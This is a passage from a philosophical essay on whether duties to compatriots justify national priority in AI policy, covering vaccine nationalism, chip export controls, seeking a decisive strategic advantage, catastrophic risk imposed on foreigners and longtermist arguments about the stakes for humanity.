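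Brighouse and Swift object that most of these goods come from belonging to a political community, so people who vote together and share public services could have them without thinking of themselves as one nation. They also doubt that the value of a relationship is enough to justify partiality within it. National relationships are equally valuable to people everywhere, so a Canadian still has to explain why she should pay for Canadian projects when the same money could help people elsewhere build up their own, or give people what they need to survive.

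The comparison with families doesn't help much to justify special duties to compatriots. Small children are helpless, and they benefit from knowing that particular adults have the job of looking after them. Parents and children also usually love each other, while most compatriots never meet.

A possible reply comes from Samuel Scheffler, who holds that special responsibilities are part of what makes such relationships valuable. Someone who never gives her friends any priority isn't really their friend. Andrew Mason makes a similar claim about citizenship, understood as equal membership of a body with great power over its members' lives. He thinks being a citizen includes a duty to put fellow citizens' needs first. Igor Primoratz doubts this, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A woman who denied having any such duty, beyond what the law demands, would still be a citizen.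 And if she could save only one of two strangers in mortal danger, a compatriot or a foreigner, it is hard to believe she would have a duty to choose the compatriot. So Scheffler's claim is much more convincing about friendship than about nationality.

*The ethics of partiality* (Lange 2022) discusses two further objections to duties that come from relationships. The voluntarist objection is that people didn't choose these relationships, and most people didn't choose their country. One reply is that some duties bind people who never agreed to them, as a grown child's duties to her parents seem to. The distributive objection is that these duties disadvantage outsiders. If A, B and C owe one another the same duties and then A and B become friends, C comes last whenever A and B can't help everyone, even though A and B already have the benefits of friendship and C may be the neediest of the three.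 The standard reply is that A and B owe each other more without owing C any less. That may work for kindness, but when the supply of a good is fixed, C still gets less. If a rich country buys the first million doses of an AI-designed vaccine for its own citizens, people elsewhere have to wait, even if the country owes them no less than before.

If Miller is right, a country has good reason to want AI systems that work well in its own language, and to keep decisions about AI in the hands of its voters. It also has reason to support citizens whose jobs disappear. Whether it has reason to seek world leadership depends on what its national project is. Brighouse and Swift observe that if commitment to the National Health Service were part of British identity, on Miller's view British people could cite their nationality as a reason to fund it. Americans who think of their country as the one that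 reaches new frontiers first could likewise cite their nationality as a reason to be first to superintelligence. But Americans can also take part in their national project by trying to change it, for example by trying to persuade their compatriots that they don't need to be first.

### A shared history and a fair return

Hurka bases national partiality on a shared history of doing good. Two nurses who kept a ward going through an epidemic have a reason to care about each other that doesn't extend to an equally good nurse in another city. Hurka argues that compatriots have a weaker reason of the same kind, because together they have built hospitals, kept the peace and supported one another in old age. On this account, nationality can differ from race because having the same skin colour isn't something people do together. The account also excludes some groups that do share a past, such as former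 prison camp guards, because what they did together gives them no reason to favour one another.

This argument is weakest in its claim that compatriots share the right kind of history. Most of them had no part in their country's best achievements, and countries do harm as well as good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions critics who emphasise how much American success owed to the unpaid labour of slaves, whose descendants might see little in that history to be loyal to. A defender can reply that ordinary cooperation over decades, such as paying for each other's schools, adds up to a great deal of good even if no single contribution is impressive. But people also do good across borders. Doctors and officials from many countries eradicated smallpox together, and researchers on several continents built modern AI from one another's published work.

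Grounding special duties in the past can support sharing the gains from AI with the people whose earlier work made it possible, but it gives a country no reason to come first in the future. A country that used superintelligence to subdue others would also give its citizens the kind of history that can't justify partiality.

Richard Dagger bases special duties to compatriots on fair return. Compatriots obey the same laws, pay taxes and sometimes fight for one another, which gives everyone safety, courts and roads. Dagger argues that people who accept these benefits owe a fair return to those whose efforts and sacrifices produced them, and concludes that compatriots should take priority over outsiders.

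McMahan accepts that fair play creates duties among compatriots. He adds a duty of gratitude to the nation itself, which has given its members a language, a body of ideas and much of what makes a decent life possible. People can owe gratitude to a country that is no better than its neighbours, just as they can to unremarkable parents. On his account, people owe this duty to the nation, and helping individual compatriots is a way of meeting it. He considers fair play and gratitude the most plausible basis for national partiality, apart from its good effects. But these duties resemble a citizen's obligation to the state more than the bond between parent and child.

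The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out several objections to the argument from gratitude. We owe gratitude to people who help us freely and for our own sake, but most compatriots obey the law out of habit or prudence, and we have already given taxes and obedience in return for many of the benefits. Fairness requires a citizen to obey the law and pay what she owes, but it doesn't follow that she must also care more about compatriots than about foreigners. Dagger says that compatriots' claim on her "extends to include" priority, but he gives no argument for the extension. A defender can point out that people are asked, in schools and at citizenship ceremonies, to accept sacrifices well beyond obeying the law. Philosophers disagree about whether reciprocity can justify asking for so much.

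Special duties to compatriots might rest on reciprocity. If taxpayers funded the university where an AI company's founders trained, and households near its data centre now pay more for electricity, the company owes these people something, perhaps through higher taxes or compensation. It can repay them whether or not it is ahead of its foreign rivals. But people abroad have also contributed. Dutch engineers build the machines that make advanced chips, Taiwanese workers run the factories, and people in Kenya have labelled training data for low pay. If duties rest on reciprocity, an American company may owe more to a data labeller in Nairobi than to a compatriot in Montana who has contributed nothing to its work.

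Even a real duty of this kind may cover only some of a compatriot's interests. In *Scope Restrictions, National Partiality, and War* (2021), Davis observes that we have special reasons to help a colleague with his work, but not with a second job he takes elsewhere.

### Living under the same state

Michael Blake argues that special duties to compatriots arise from state coercion. A state makes people pay taxes, respect its property laws and go to prison when they break its rules. Because this restricts their freedom, the state owes everyone it coerces a justification that they could reasonably accept. A poor citizen can ask why she should obey laws that leave her with so much less than her neighbours, and her government owes her an answer. It doesn't owe a foreigner that answer because he doesn't live under those laws, though he may still be entitled to help if he is desperately poor.

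*States of Risk* (2007) briefly objects that exposure to coercion as such does not follow national boundaries. Border guards use force against people who aren't citizens. American export controls stop a Chinese company from buying chips and a Dutch one from selling the machines to make them. Blake's defenders can reply that a state regulates its residents' lives much more thoroughly than anyone else's, and that coercion at the border needs a separate justification. That reply is reasonable as long as the state's power over foreigners remains limited.

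When officials use AI to decide who receives welfare payments or goes to prison, Blake's ground gives the people affected a strong claim to an explanation and an appeal. If AI makes the owners of data centres extremely rich while other citizens lose their wages, the same ground gives those citizens a claim to a larger share of the wealth. But it is a poor argument for world domination, because a country with a decisive strategic advantage could coerce people everywhere and would then owe all of them the kind of justification it now owes its citizens. Its reason for treating its own citizens differently would weaken as its domination of foreigners became more complete.

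*States of Risk* proposes grounding special duties to compatriots in shared risk rather than coercion or mutual benefit. Compatriots are exposed together to abuse by their state, bad political choices and pressure to conform. One could fill in the argument by adding that people who keep a dangerous institution going owe something to the others it endangers. A voter who supports facial recognition for the police exposes her compatriots to wrongful arrest, so she owes them safeguards, such as a rule that nobody may be detained on a computer match alone.

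But powerful states also endanger foreigners, who can't vote against their leaders. A villager who lives under the flight path of another country's autonomous drones is at serious risk of abuse by that country. The argument's defenders can reply that he doesn't face the daily risks of living under that country's police and majorities. *States of Risk* accepts that the argument has limits, and also derives from it a demanding duty to help other societies. The argument gives citizens a special reason to watch their own government's use of AI for surveillance and weapons. It might also support strong national defences, since a state that can't protect its people exposes them to abuse by others.

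Primoratz's case for what he calls ethical patriotism is similar. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks people who benefit from their country's wrongs, or who knowingly accept the comforts of belonging to a country that commits them, bear a small part of the responsibility. They should therefore take a special interest in whether it acts justly at home and abroad. On this view, an American should worry more about harm to Yemenis from American AI weapons than from Chinese ones, because the American weapons are used partly in her name. This special duty concerns the conduct of one's own country, but the people it protects may all be foreigners.

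### Duties to everyone, divided among states

Robert Goodin derives special duties to compatriots from duties that everyone has to everyone else, so his view requires no basic partiality. People would carry out these general duties badly if each tried to look after the whole world. Goodin sees states as a way of dividing up the work of protecting humanity. Similarly, on a crowded coast, it makes sense to give each lifeguard a stretch of beach. The lifeguard at the north end then has a special duty to swimmers there, although they matter no more than swimmers at the south end.

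McMahan traces the argument to William Paley, who thought that people manage their own affairs and families with more knowledge and success than they could manage a neighbour's. McMahan objects that this no longer holds for rich people, who can often do more for the poor abroad than those people's own relatives or compatriots can. He also thinks the argument gives the wrong reason, because no parent believes that she is responsible for her child merely because the arrangement is efficient. Goodin accepts the corresponding conclusion about nations, that our fellow countrymen "are not so very special after all", though patriots may find that this misses the whole point of their loyalty.

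The complaint about the wrong reason seems much stronger in the case of parents than in the case of governments. It isn't strange for a citizen to think that her government looks after her because somebody has to, and that other governments should do the same for people elsewhere. The complaint about effectiveness is harder to answer because it depends on how well the present division of labour works.

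Dividing responsibility among national governments works well in some parts of AI policy. A French agency can inspect a laboratory in Paris more easily than an agency in Jakarta can, so France should take responsibility for it. The division works badly when a government can't protect its own people, as when Malawi's government can't inspect the laboratories in California whose mistakes might endanger Malawians. Just as one lifeguard has to watch the whole beach if the other can't swim, Goodin's reasoning would require the governments that host the leading laboratories to protect people whose own governments can't.

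Goodin's view also makes any national AI effort conditional on its benefit to everyone. A government may subsidise its own laboratories and train its own experts as long as this is a good way of serving people everywhere. If its haste to beat a rival raises the risk of an accident that would hurt people everywhere, the effort is no longer justified, even if the country's own citizens would still expect to gain. Goodin's view could support one country taking the lead only if people everywhere would be better off as a result. In practice, this means showing that the country has better values than its rivals.

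### What the grounds support together

Arneson (2013), in *Is Patriotism Immoral?*, examines recent arguments for a duty to favour one's own nation and finds none of them good enough. Even if he is right, favouring one's nation could still be permissible. Primoratz, for example, regards ordinary patriotism as a preference that is permissible within limits but has no moral value in itself.

A person can also accept several of these grounds at once, since, as McMahan notes, different justifications can apply to the same relationship. They reinforce each other only where they support the same policy, and they converge far more on protecting people at home than on leading in AI. A duty to protect compatriots implies a duty to lead only with the further premise that compatriots can't be safe or prosperous unless their country is ahead. That premise is a claim about AI and what rivals would do,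 which no account of what compatriots owe each other can establish.

| Ground | What it supports in AI policy | Weakest premise |
|---|---|---|
| Morality learned in a community | Protecting the institutions that sustain people's morality; possibly a race, if the nation's survival or large interests depend on it | The nation is the community that matters most |
| National relationships valuable in themselves | AI in the national language, democratic control and support for displaced workers; leadership only if it is part of the national project | The value comes from nationality, and it justifies putting compatriots first |
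| A shared history of doing good | Sharing the gains with people whose past work made AI possible | Compatriots share a good history that outsiders had little part in |
| Fair return for shared sacrifice | Taxes, compensation and help for those who bore the costs, including some foreigners | Fairness requires special concern beyond obeying the law |
| Shared subjection to a coercive state | Explanations, appeals and a fair distribution of gains for people under the state's laws | Only residents face coercion that needs this kind of justification |
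| Shared exposure to state abuse | Limits on surveillance, protection from attack and aid to other societies | The relevant risks fall mainly on compatriots |
| A division of duties owed to everyone | National regulation and research while they serve everyone, and protection for people whose states can't provide it | The present division of labour works well |

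## What national partiality permits and what it rules out

A special duty to help compatriots does not by itself permit harming outsiders. Suppose a government has an AI doctor that can treat one million patients, but two million people need it, half of them its own citizens and half in a neighbouring country. The government could reserve every place for its citizens. If instead only the neighbour had an AI doctor, the government could seize it. In both cases a million citizens get care and a million foreigners go without, but many people who would accept the first policy would call the second robbery.

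### Helping compatriots and harming outsiders

McMahan thinks partiality has the widest scope when people hand out benefits they have no duty to give. A mother may buy her son an expensive present even if spending the money on toys for poorer children would do more good. Partiality still counts for something when she can't save everyone from harm, and most people think she may rescue her own child rather than two strangers. It counts for much less when she would cause the harm herself. She may not kill an innocent child for organs to save her own two children, even though more children would survive. McMahan expects the limits to be stricter between compatriots, because nationality is a weaker basis for partiality than family.

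He makes exceptions even for benefits, because favouritism is unjust when need or desert should decide who gets something. For example, a Japanese official who allocates computing time for a fund that serves the world's sickest patients can't put Japanese patients first.

Governments often outbid other countries, enforce patents and ban exports, which falls somewhere between giving presents and taking organs. Beaton, Gadomski and colleagues (2021), in *Crisis Nationalism*, distinguish failing to help people from depriving them of something or blocking their access to it. A villager who won't share her water fails to help her neighbours, but if she buys the only well and locks it, she deprives them. They admit that it is hard to say when a country violates a human right and when it merely fails to fulfil one. But they say the Trump administration was depriving others when it tried to buy up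 the available world stock of remdesivir, an antiviral drug used against Covid-19.

### Moderate patriotism

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Stephen Nathanson's definition of patriotism has four parts: special affection for one's country, a sense of identification with it, special concern for its well-being, and willingness to sacrifice for its good. None of these determines how a patriot may treat other countries. Nathanson's moderate patriot also has some concern for people elsewhere, and she promotes her country's interests only by means that respect their rights. An extreme patriot has no such concern and accepts no limits on the means. A moderate American patriot could want American AI companies to win customers abroad, but she couldn't support bribing a foreign regulator or sabotaging a rival's laboratory.

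MacIntyre thought patriotism becomes empty when it is kept within the bounds of impartial morality, because it then gives way whenever the two seriously conflict. A moderate patriot can reply that she still does a great deal for her country that she wouldn't do for any other, just as a footballer who refuses to foul still plays for her own team. Some cosmopolitans make the opposite complaint, that she still favours people because of where they were born. Whether she can answer them depends on what grounds special duties to compatriots.

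Moderate patriots also need to know which rights foreigners have. If foreigners have rights only against violence, theft and fraud, a moderate patriot may keep a cure for malaria at home while children abroad die of the disease. If they also have a right to basic medicine, she may not withhold it. So two moderate patriots could disagree about much of AI policy.

### Partiality within fair global rules

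One common interpretation of cosmopolitanism, which Tan describes in *Cosmopolitan Impartiality and Patriotic Partiality* (2005), requires principles for distributing resources to apply equally to everyone in the world. Tan argues in *Justice without Borders* (2004) that this leaves room for patriotism, though it seems not to. He argues that global justice limits what people may do for their country, but that within those limits their patriotic commitments have a worth of their own. In *Boundary making and equal concern* (2005), he similarly argues that liberal nationalists can give compatriots some priority without abandoning equal concern for all persons.

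Under a fair tax system, parents who have paid their taxes may spend what is left on their daughter's piano lessons, but they may not evade tax to pay for them. Likewise, a country that has done its fair share for the rest of the world could spend what remains on its own schools and laboratories. Goodin would also allow this, but only because dividing up the work in this way serves everyone.

McMahan points out that a principle can be impartial in form and still permit a lot of partiality in practice. "Everyone may favour their own nation" mentions no particular nation, but it doesn't specify how much favouritism is allowed. Tan's limit is more demanding because it also requires the background rules to be just. It is hard to apply at present because those rules are unjust. If a rich country owes part of its wealth to others, it is unclear how much it may still do for its own citizens. *Crisis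 Nationalism*, which Tan wrote with three other philosophers, gives a partial answer for vaccines.

### Davis on scope and war

In *Scope Restrictions, National Partiality, and War*, Davis separates the strength of a reason for partiality from its scope, meaning the goods and contexts it covers. In an example he borrows from Sarah Stroud, a violinist might be allowed to help the cellist in her quintet buy a new bow instead of giving the money to famine relief, because they need the bow to play together. She has no such justification if the cellist needs money for something unrelated to the quintet. But a parent's reasons cover nearly everything in a child's life.

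Davis thinks compatriots are more like members of a trade union than like parents and children. They have reasons to favour one another with respect to many goods, including health, safety and education, but only within their shared institutions and common life. He imagines two compatriots on separate holidays who survive the same plane crash, along with dozens of people from other countries. If one of them controls the scarce supplies, he has no special reason to favour the other, though he would if they were brothers. If a ship from their country's navy arrives with room for only a few survivors, its crew has reason to take compatriots first, because the navy is one of the institutions they share. A fishing crew from the same country has no such reason.

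Outsiders can also make nationality relevant. In another of Davis's cases, terrorists attack two beach resorts, choosing each because of its guests' nationality. He argues that the victims then have reason to help their compatriots first.

Davis uses these cases to defend partiality in war. Hurka had argued that a father may throw a grenade to save his daughter from an attacker even if it also kills several bystanders, and that a nation may similarly give its own civilians some preference over enemy civilians whom it would kill as a side effect. David Lefkowitz and Cécile Fabre object that nobody may prefer a compatriot's life in this way outside war. Miller likewise thinks it would be wrong in peacetime to divert a runaway trolley from a compatriot towards a foreigner. Davis replies that peacetime cases like this resemble the plane crash, because nationality is incidental to them. A war,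 by contrast, usually threatens the institutions that compatriots share, and the enemy often attacks people because of their nationality.

An objector to Davis's account imagines a man who is about to take away Bob's life-saving medical device and can be stopped only with a grenade that will also kill two foreign bystanders. On Davis's account, it seems to matter whether Bob bought the device himself or got it from a public health service. Davis accepts that it does, and adds that war changes the context far more than the source of a medical device does. But it is hard to believe that the two bystanders' lives could depend on who paid for the device. Shared institutions seem to explain whom a government should help first much better than whom it may kill. Davis concedes that he has shown only that nationality matters in war, not that it matters enough to justify serious harm to outsiders.

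His distinction also applies to AI. If attackers launched a cyberattack on Japan's power grid because it is Japan's, nationality would be relevant. An accidental release of an AI-designed virus that infects everyone would be more like the plane crash, although Japan's health service could still treat its own patients first.

### How much vaccine a government may keep

In ordinary times, a rich government that favours its citizens often puts their less urgent interests ahead of more urgent ones abroad. In a pandemic, people everywhere may need the same scarce medicine to survive, so the case for putting compatriots first looks stronger. Beaton and colleagues call this kind of priority "crisis nationalism". They cite campaigners' figures from December 2020 showing that rich countries with 14% of the world's population had secured 53% of the most promising Covid-19 vaccines. Omnia's *Nationalism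 in Times of Crisis* reports a Duke University estimate that affluent countries had bought 54% of doses, enough to vaccinate their populations twice over, while less advantaged countries could vaccinate only a third of their citizens.

Miller had discussed such a case in 2007, imagining a flu pandemic in which a government has only enough vaccine for a limited number of vulnerable people. He thought it could treat all its vulnerable citizens before sending any surplus abroad, even if some foreigners were in greater danger and would get nothing from their own health services. But he also held that a government that can't meet foreigners' basic needs for now must work on the background conditions so that it eventually can.

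Beaton and colleagues accept that a government may sometimes put its own people first, but they find this morally questionable if it denies other countries an equivalent chance to get life-saving goods, worsens existing global injustice, or depends on unfair advantages. They also require good faith, which means the government must weigh foreigners' needs seriously before it decides, and then act to offset the harm. For example, it could suspend patents so that others can make vaccines, or pay for aid to countries whose economies are in lockdown.

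If a country of 10 million people has bought enough vaccine for 30 million, and 2 million of its people are old or ill enough to be in serious danger, Miller would let it vaccinate those 2 million first. The next 8 million courses would go to healthier people and help the country reopen its restaurants. Beaton and colleagues regard hoarding vaccine for a return to full normality as bad faith if people elsewhere are still dying prematurely, at least assuming that a fair distribution minimises such deaths. The last 20 million courses would protect nobody at home. So the government would have to start sharing when its next course would mainly restore normal life at home but could prevent an early death abroad. Before then, it should begin helping other countries make or buy vaccines.

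People who base national partiality on shared institutions can't easily escape this limit. Two people can't cancel what they owe everyone else by setting up a cooperative and promising to help each other, and Beaton and colleagues argue that citizens of a state can't either. Goodin's view is even stricter about rich countries, though it could let a poor country with weak hospitals keep extra doses if this reduced deaths worldwide. *Nationalism in New Zealand Media During the COVID-19 Pandemic* describes a nationalist view on which helping foreigners is often more a matter of charity than of justice. Someone who held that view might praise a government for sharing but wouldn't say it was obliged to.

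Beaton and colleagues write that partiality seems unjustifiable if systemic global injustice enables a country like Canada to stockpile vaccines. This condition may rule out too much, since rich countries might also owe their good schools and clean water to unfair advantages, and few people think they should stop providing them. Good faith is also hard to check, because a government can discuss foreigners' needs at length and still hoard vaccines. Its patent policy and aid budget are better evidence than its discussions.

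### Five acts in AI policy

A government that puts its citizens first could fund AI at home, keep the benefits there, deny chips to a rival, seek a decisive strategic advantage, or impose a risk of catastrophe on foreigners. Nathanson, Tan, McMahan and Davis developed their views without these policies in mind, so one has to infer what each would accept.

| Act | Nathanson | Tan | McMahan | Davis (whether nationality is relevant) |
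|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funding national AI | Yes | Yes, with resources that are fairly the country's own | Yes | Yes |
| Keeping its benefits at home | Yes, unless foreigners have a right to them | Yes, once the country has met its global duties | Yes, but less freely if lives depend on them | Yes, if public institutions provide them |
| Denying chips to a rival | Only if it violates no rights | Only if fair global rules would allow it | Doubtful if the rival's loss is the means to the gain | Yes, if the rival threatens the nation |
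| Seeking a decisive strategic advantage | No | No | No | Perhaps, for national defence |
| Imposing a risk of catastrophe | No, unless the risk is tiny | No, unless fair rules would allow it | Very rarely | Mostly not |

Funding AI at home is the easiest act of national partiality to justify. A Kenyan government that pays for a Swahili language model benefits its citizens without taking anything from outsiders. This justification depends on the money being the country's own to spend, which Tan would question if the country had neglected its global duties. A strict impartialist would also ask whether the money could do more good elsewhere. Even a subsidy can deprive others when supply is fixed. If factories can make only so many advanced chips in a year, a rich government that buys most of them for its own laboratories may leave a university in Ghana with none.

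Whether a government may keep the benefits at home depends on how scarce they are and how badly outsiders need them. Computing time is scarce in the way that vaccine doses were, so a health service could reserve some for its own patients. But if an AI system finds the formula for a new malaria drug, sharing the formula takes no medicine away from anyone at home. If nobody will fund such research without the prospect of profit, that is a good reason to charge rich countries for the drug, but a poor one for keeping it from people who can't pay. Under all four views, a government may put its citizens first when the benefit is only a convenience, such as a better assistant for filing taxes.

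Americans who decline to sell their own chips to China withhold a benefit, but when their government presses a Dutch company not to sell chipmaking machines there, it deprives people by blocking a trade between two willing parties. Whether the controls are justified depends on what the rival would do with the chips. If the chips would guide missiles at American cities, keeping them out of China prevents a harm, and slower progress in Chinese hospitals is a side effect that the controls should keep small. If the purpose is to keep Americans richer than the Chinese, China's loss is the means to America's gain, which is hard to reconcile with McMahan's limits. Defenders can reply that a company with better chips also hurts its competitors, but it does so by offering customers more, whereas an export ban leaves customers with less.

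Only extreme forms of patriotism clearly permit a government to seek a decisive strategic advantage for its own people's sake. MacIntyre's might permit it if the nation's survival were at stake. A moderate patriot can't endorse a plan to dominate everyone else, because people in other countries have a right to govern themselves. The nationalism that McMahan takes seriously grants every nation some control over its own affairs, so it can't endorse such a plan either. McMahan hopes that nations will become less aggressive, as families have. Aristocratic families once fought one another for land and power, but most modern families are devoted to their members without trying to rule their neighbours.

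Even if a government promised never to use such an advantage, others would have to rely on that promise and could do little if a later government broke it. The case for seeking dominance depends on whether the nation could be safe without it. If it could, seeking dominance is wrong on all the moderate views. Otherwise, the argument becomes one about self-defence.

Imposing a risk of catastrophe differs from taking a child's organs, because the government doesn't want the harm and gains nothing from it. Hurka's argument about the grenade suggests that partiality might justify some harm as a side effect. But suppose that skipping a year of safety tests would save 10,000 Americans and nobody else, while adding a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that kills 80 million people. That risk amounts to 80,000 expected deaths, about 3,000 of them American. In expectation, Americans would gain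 7,000 lives on balance and foreigners would lose 77,000. The policy is therefore acceptable only to someone who gives an American more than 11 times the concern weight of a foreigner, which is a lot of extra weight to give a stranger for being a fellow citizen. And if foreigners have a right not to bear such risks, no concern weight can justify the policy.

The argument depends on whether foreigners could reasonably accept the risk. Car drivers also endanger strangers, but those strangers use the same roads and can usually vote for the people who set the speed limits. A farmer in Peru has no vote on how fast American or Chinese laboratories develop AI, and may get little from their success. If he shared in the gains and his government had a say in the safety rules, imposing a small risk on him would be easier to defend, and the defence wouldn't rely on national partiality.

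### Is denying a rival dominance self-defence?

Supporters of a national lead can reply that they don't need partiality for most of this. A woman who fights off an attacker is defending her right not to be attacked. She isn't claiming that her life is worth more than his, or that she may favour herself. Likewise, Amodei warns that China could dominate democracies militarily, and people could resist that threat without caring more about compatriots than about anyone else. According to Davis, even Fabre, a critic of national partiality in war, allows citizens to defend rights they hold jointly, which doesn't require giving their lives any special status.

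The reply is right but limited in scope. It can justify missile defences, protection for power grids and narrow limits on selling chips for weapons. A Brazilian with no attachment to America could agree that America may do these things if the threat is real.

Self-defence, though, is justified only against a wrongful threat, and only if the response is necessary and the harm it does is proportionate. A rival that is building powerful AI hasn't yet attacked anyone, and may be building it because it is afraid too. A man whose neighbour has bought a gun may lock his doors, but he may not shoot the neighbour or take control of every house in the street as a precaution. So a country can cite self-defence to justify stopping a rival from gaining dominance, but it needs a further argument to justify gaining dominance of its own.

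Someone might further argue that no balance of power can last, so either America or China will dominate. Americans would then have a security reason to prefer that it not be China, but Brazilians would live under another country's dominance either way. They would need some other reason to prefer American dominance, such as a share of control over how America used its power.

The reply also fails to justify putting bystanders at risk for compatriots' sake. Fabre imagines a Frenchman who can save his own life only by killing his attacker and, unavoidably, a bystander. He can choose whether the bystander is French or German, and Fabre argues that he may not give the French bystander's life more weight because of nationality. Someone who disagrees with her is relying on partiality again. Likewise, a government that skips safety tests to stay ahead of a rival can't justify endangering Peruvians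 merely by citing the rival's threat to its own citizens, because the Peruvians aren't threatening anyone. It would have to show that the Peruvians would be in even more danger if the rival won.

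## Whether stakes for all humanity outweigh duties to compatriots

A common argument holds that even if a government owes its citizens more than it owes foreigners, that duty must give way when billions of lives, or the whole future of humanity, are at stake, as they might be with superintelligence. The argument compares the government to a surgeon who has promised to collect her son from school. She should normally keep her promise. But if a train crashes near her hospital that afternoon, she should stay and operate because too many lives depend on her, even though she still owes her son something.

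Whether the argument works depends partly on whether the extra weight that compatriots get keeps growing as the stakes grow.

### Multiplied and capped partiality

The simplest way to model partiality is to multiply compatriots' interests by a fixed concern weight. Samuel Scheffler took this approach to a person's own interests in *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982). Utilitarians require people to count their own happiness for no more than a stranger's. Scheffler found this too demanding and proposed an agent-centred prerogative, which lets each person give his own interests "a certain proportionately greater weight" (quoted in Mogensen, *Moral demands and the far future*). Scheffler was writing about people's own projects and commitments, so applying the prerogative to compatriots goes beyond what he said.

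If each American counts ten times as much as a foreigner, saving one American balances saving ten foreigners, and saving all 340 million Americans balances saving 3.4 billion foreigners. Raising the stakes on both sides in proportion never weakens the preference. But one could also cap the total extra weight, for example at one million lives. Each compatriot would then count ten times as much as a foreigner until the extra weight reached the cap, and further compatriots would count the same as everyone else.

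| Compatriots saved | Foreigners who balance them with a weight of 10 | Foreigners who balance them if the extra can't exceed 1 million lives |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 million | 1 million |
| 1 million | 10 million | 2 million |
| 340 million | 3.4 billion | 341 million |

The two models give the same results for small rescues. But when the whole nation is at stake, the cap leaves almost no partiality, since each American counts for about 1.003 foreigners on average.

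Some people would excuse a navy crew for rescuing one of its own sailors rather than nine foreign ones. Far fewer would excuse a government for saving all 340 million Americans and letting 3 billion other people die, although counting each compatriot's life as 10 foreign lives would justify both choices. A more populous country could justify such a choice with a smaller weight. China has about 1.4 billion people and the rest of the world about 6.8 billion, so a weight of 5 would allow its government to save its own people and let everyone else die.

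Judgements about parents also suggest that partiality weakens as more is at stake. Mogensen (2022), in *The only ethical argument for positive δ*, observes that if we allow a parent to buy her child an expensive present rather than help children in extreme poverty, we in effect allow her to weight her own child's welfare hundreds or thousands of times more than theirs. Many people who would allow this would object if she saved her own child's life instead of the lives of a thousand other children.

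But a strict cap goes too far in the other direction. If the American government could protect either all 340 million Americans or 350 million foreigners from a deadly virus, the cap in the table would require it to choose the foreigners. Most people would probably let it protect its own citizens. So common judgement seems to give compatriots extra weight that shrinks as the stakes grow but doesn't vanish. Nobody has reliable intuitions about billions of deaths, though, so these reactions are weak evidence about exactly how the weight shrinks.

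Different grounds for special duties also support different ways of weighting compatriots' interests. If each citizen has her own claim on her government, there seems to be no reason to give the two-hundred-millionth citizen's claim less extra weight than the first's, which favours a multiplier. If citizens owe one another a fair return for past sacrifices, the debt has a limit, which favours a cap.

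Even if partiality multiplies the weight of compatriots' interests, the interests of all future people would still outweigh them. Mogensen's *Moral demands and the far future* uses a fairly cautious projection in which a billion people live on Earth at any time for another billion years, which gives about 10^16 (ten million billion) future lives. Reducing the risk of extinction by one in a hundred million is then worth 100 million lives in expectation. A person may refuse to give up her life for a slightly larger reduction only if she may value it above the lives of 100 million strangers.

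Projections that include settlements around other stars and minds running on computers raise the required weight to about 10^20, even for someone who gives them only a 1% chance of being right. A person who applied that weight wouldn't have to accept a one-in-ten-billion risk of death to save everyone now alive. Mogensen rightly finds this incredible. The arithmetic is just as lopsided for a nation. On the cautious projection, a one-in-a-million change in the risk of extinction is worth 10 billion lives, about three times the value of all living Americans if each is given a weight of 10.

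### The argument from high stakes

These numbers matter only if large stakes can override other moral considerations. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, argue that they can. Strong longtermism is the view that in the most important decisions people face today, the effects on the far future matter most. Greaves and MacAskill first defend it as a claim about which options have the best expected results. They then argue that people ought to choose such an option when the stakes are very high, no serious side-constraint (such as a ban on torture) rules it out, and the personal sacrifices are comparatively minor. They think today's most important decisions meet all three conditions.

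In support, *The Case for Strong Longtermism* points to wartime, when people plausibly lose their usual freedom to enjoy luxuries, live with their families or avoid serious risks to their lives. It also mentions Kant's view that one may not lie even to save a friend, which most people reject because it ignores how much is at stake. The paper allows exceptions, such as a permission always to save one's own child.

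The wartime example is a little awkward for a cosmopolitan, because Britons who gave up their family lives in 1940 did so largely for Britain. Their sacrifice shows that high stakes can override people's freedom to put their own lives first, but it doesn't show that high stakes override what a nation owes its members. Greaves and MacAskill mainly discuss people deciding where to donate money or which career to take, who usually break no duty by helping the far future. A government that delays an AI system to make it safer may also delay a cancer drug its citizens were counting on. The argument applies to that government only if the duty it breaks by delaying is minor compared with the stakes. That seems right if the delay means a year of slower economic growth, but it is less obvious if thousands of patients will die waiting.

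*In defense of stakes sensitivity* argues for the underlying principle, which it calls "extremely modest". Moderate deontologists, who believe in rules against harming people even for good ends, already accept that sufficiently high stakes can override the most serious of those rules. If so, it would be strange if such stakes could not also override a duty to benefit compatriots.

In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen thinks the principle is false. He uses T. M. Scanlon's example of Jones, who is trapped in a television station's transmitter room and receiving painful electric shocks. The only way to free him is to interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match with an hour left. Many people think one should save Jones however many viewers are watching. Yet the viewers' enjoyment is good, and with enough viewers, its total value could exceed the badness of Jones's suffering. If so, saving him would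 be right however high the stakes, even though leaving him there would have the better result.

This matters for the far future because a safety policy usually gives each future person only a tiny chance of a benefit, while a hospital can give a known patient a large benefit almost for certain. Greaves and MacAskill reply that the same objection would imply that no Briton had a duty to fight in the Second World War, since each one's fighting gave any other person only a tiny expected benefit, yet some Britons surely had that duty. But they concede in a footnote that none of their examples involves passing up a chance to save many identified people. Karri Heikkinen argues that views on which small benefits can't be added up do conflict with strong longtermism, and that longtermists would do better to argue against those views than to accommodate them.

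The World Cup example is less troubling when the people at risk are alive now. An AI catastrophe could kill billions of foreigners, each of whom would lose as much as any compatriot could. A government that traded their safety for its own citizens' convenience would be like someone who left Jones to suffer so that viewers could keep watching the match.

Another of Mogensen's objections concerns only the far future. Large policies change who meets whom and when people have children, so after a few centuries they change who exists. People born into a ruined world may have no complaint against us if they would never have existed otherwise. So even if a better future is worth more than anything else, we may have no overriding duty to bring it about. Greaves and MacAskill answer that the same reasoning would excuse governments from fighting climate change, since most of the damage will fall on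 people not yet born. This reply is strong, but it doesn't explain how much the living owe these future people.

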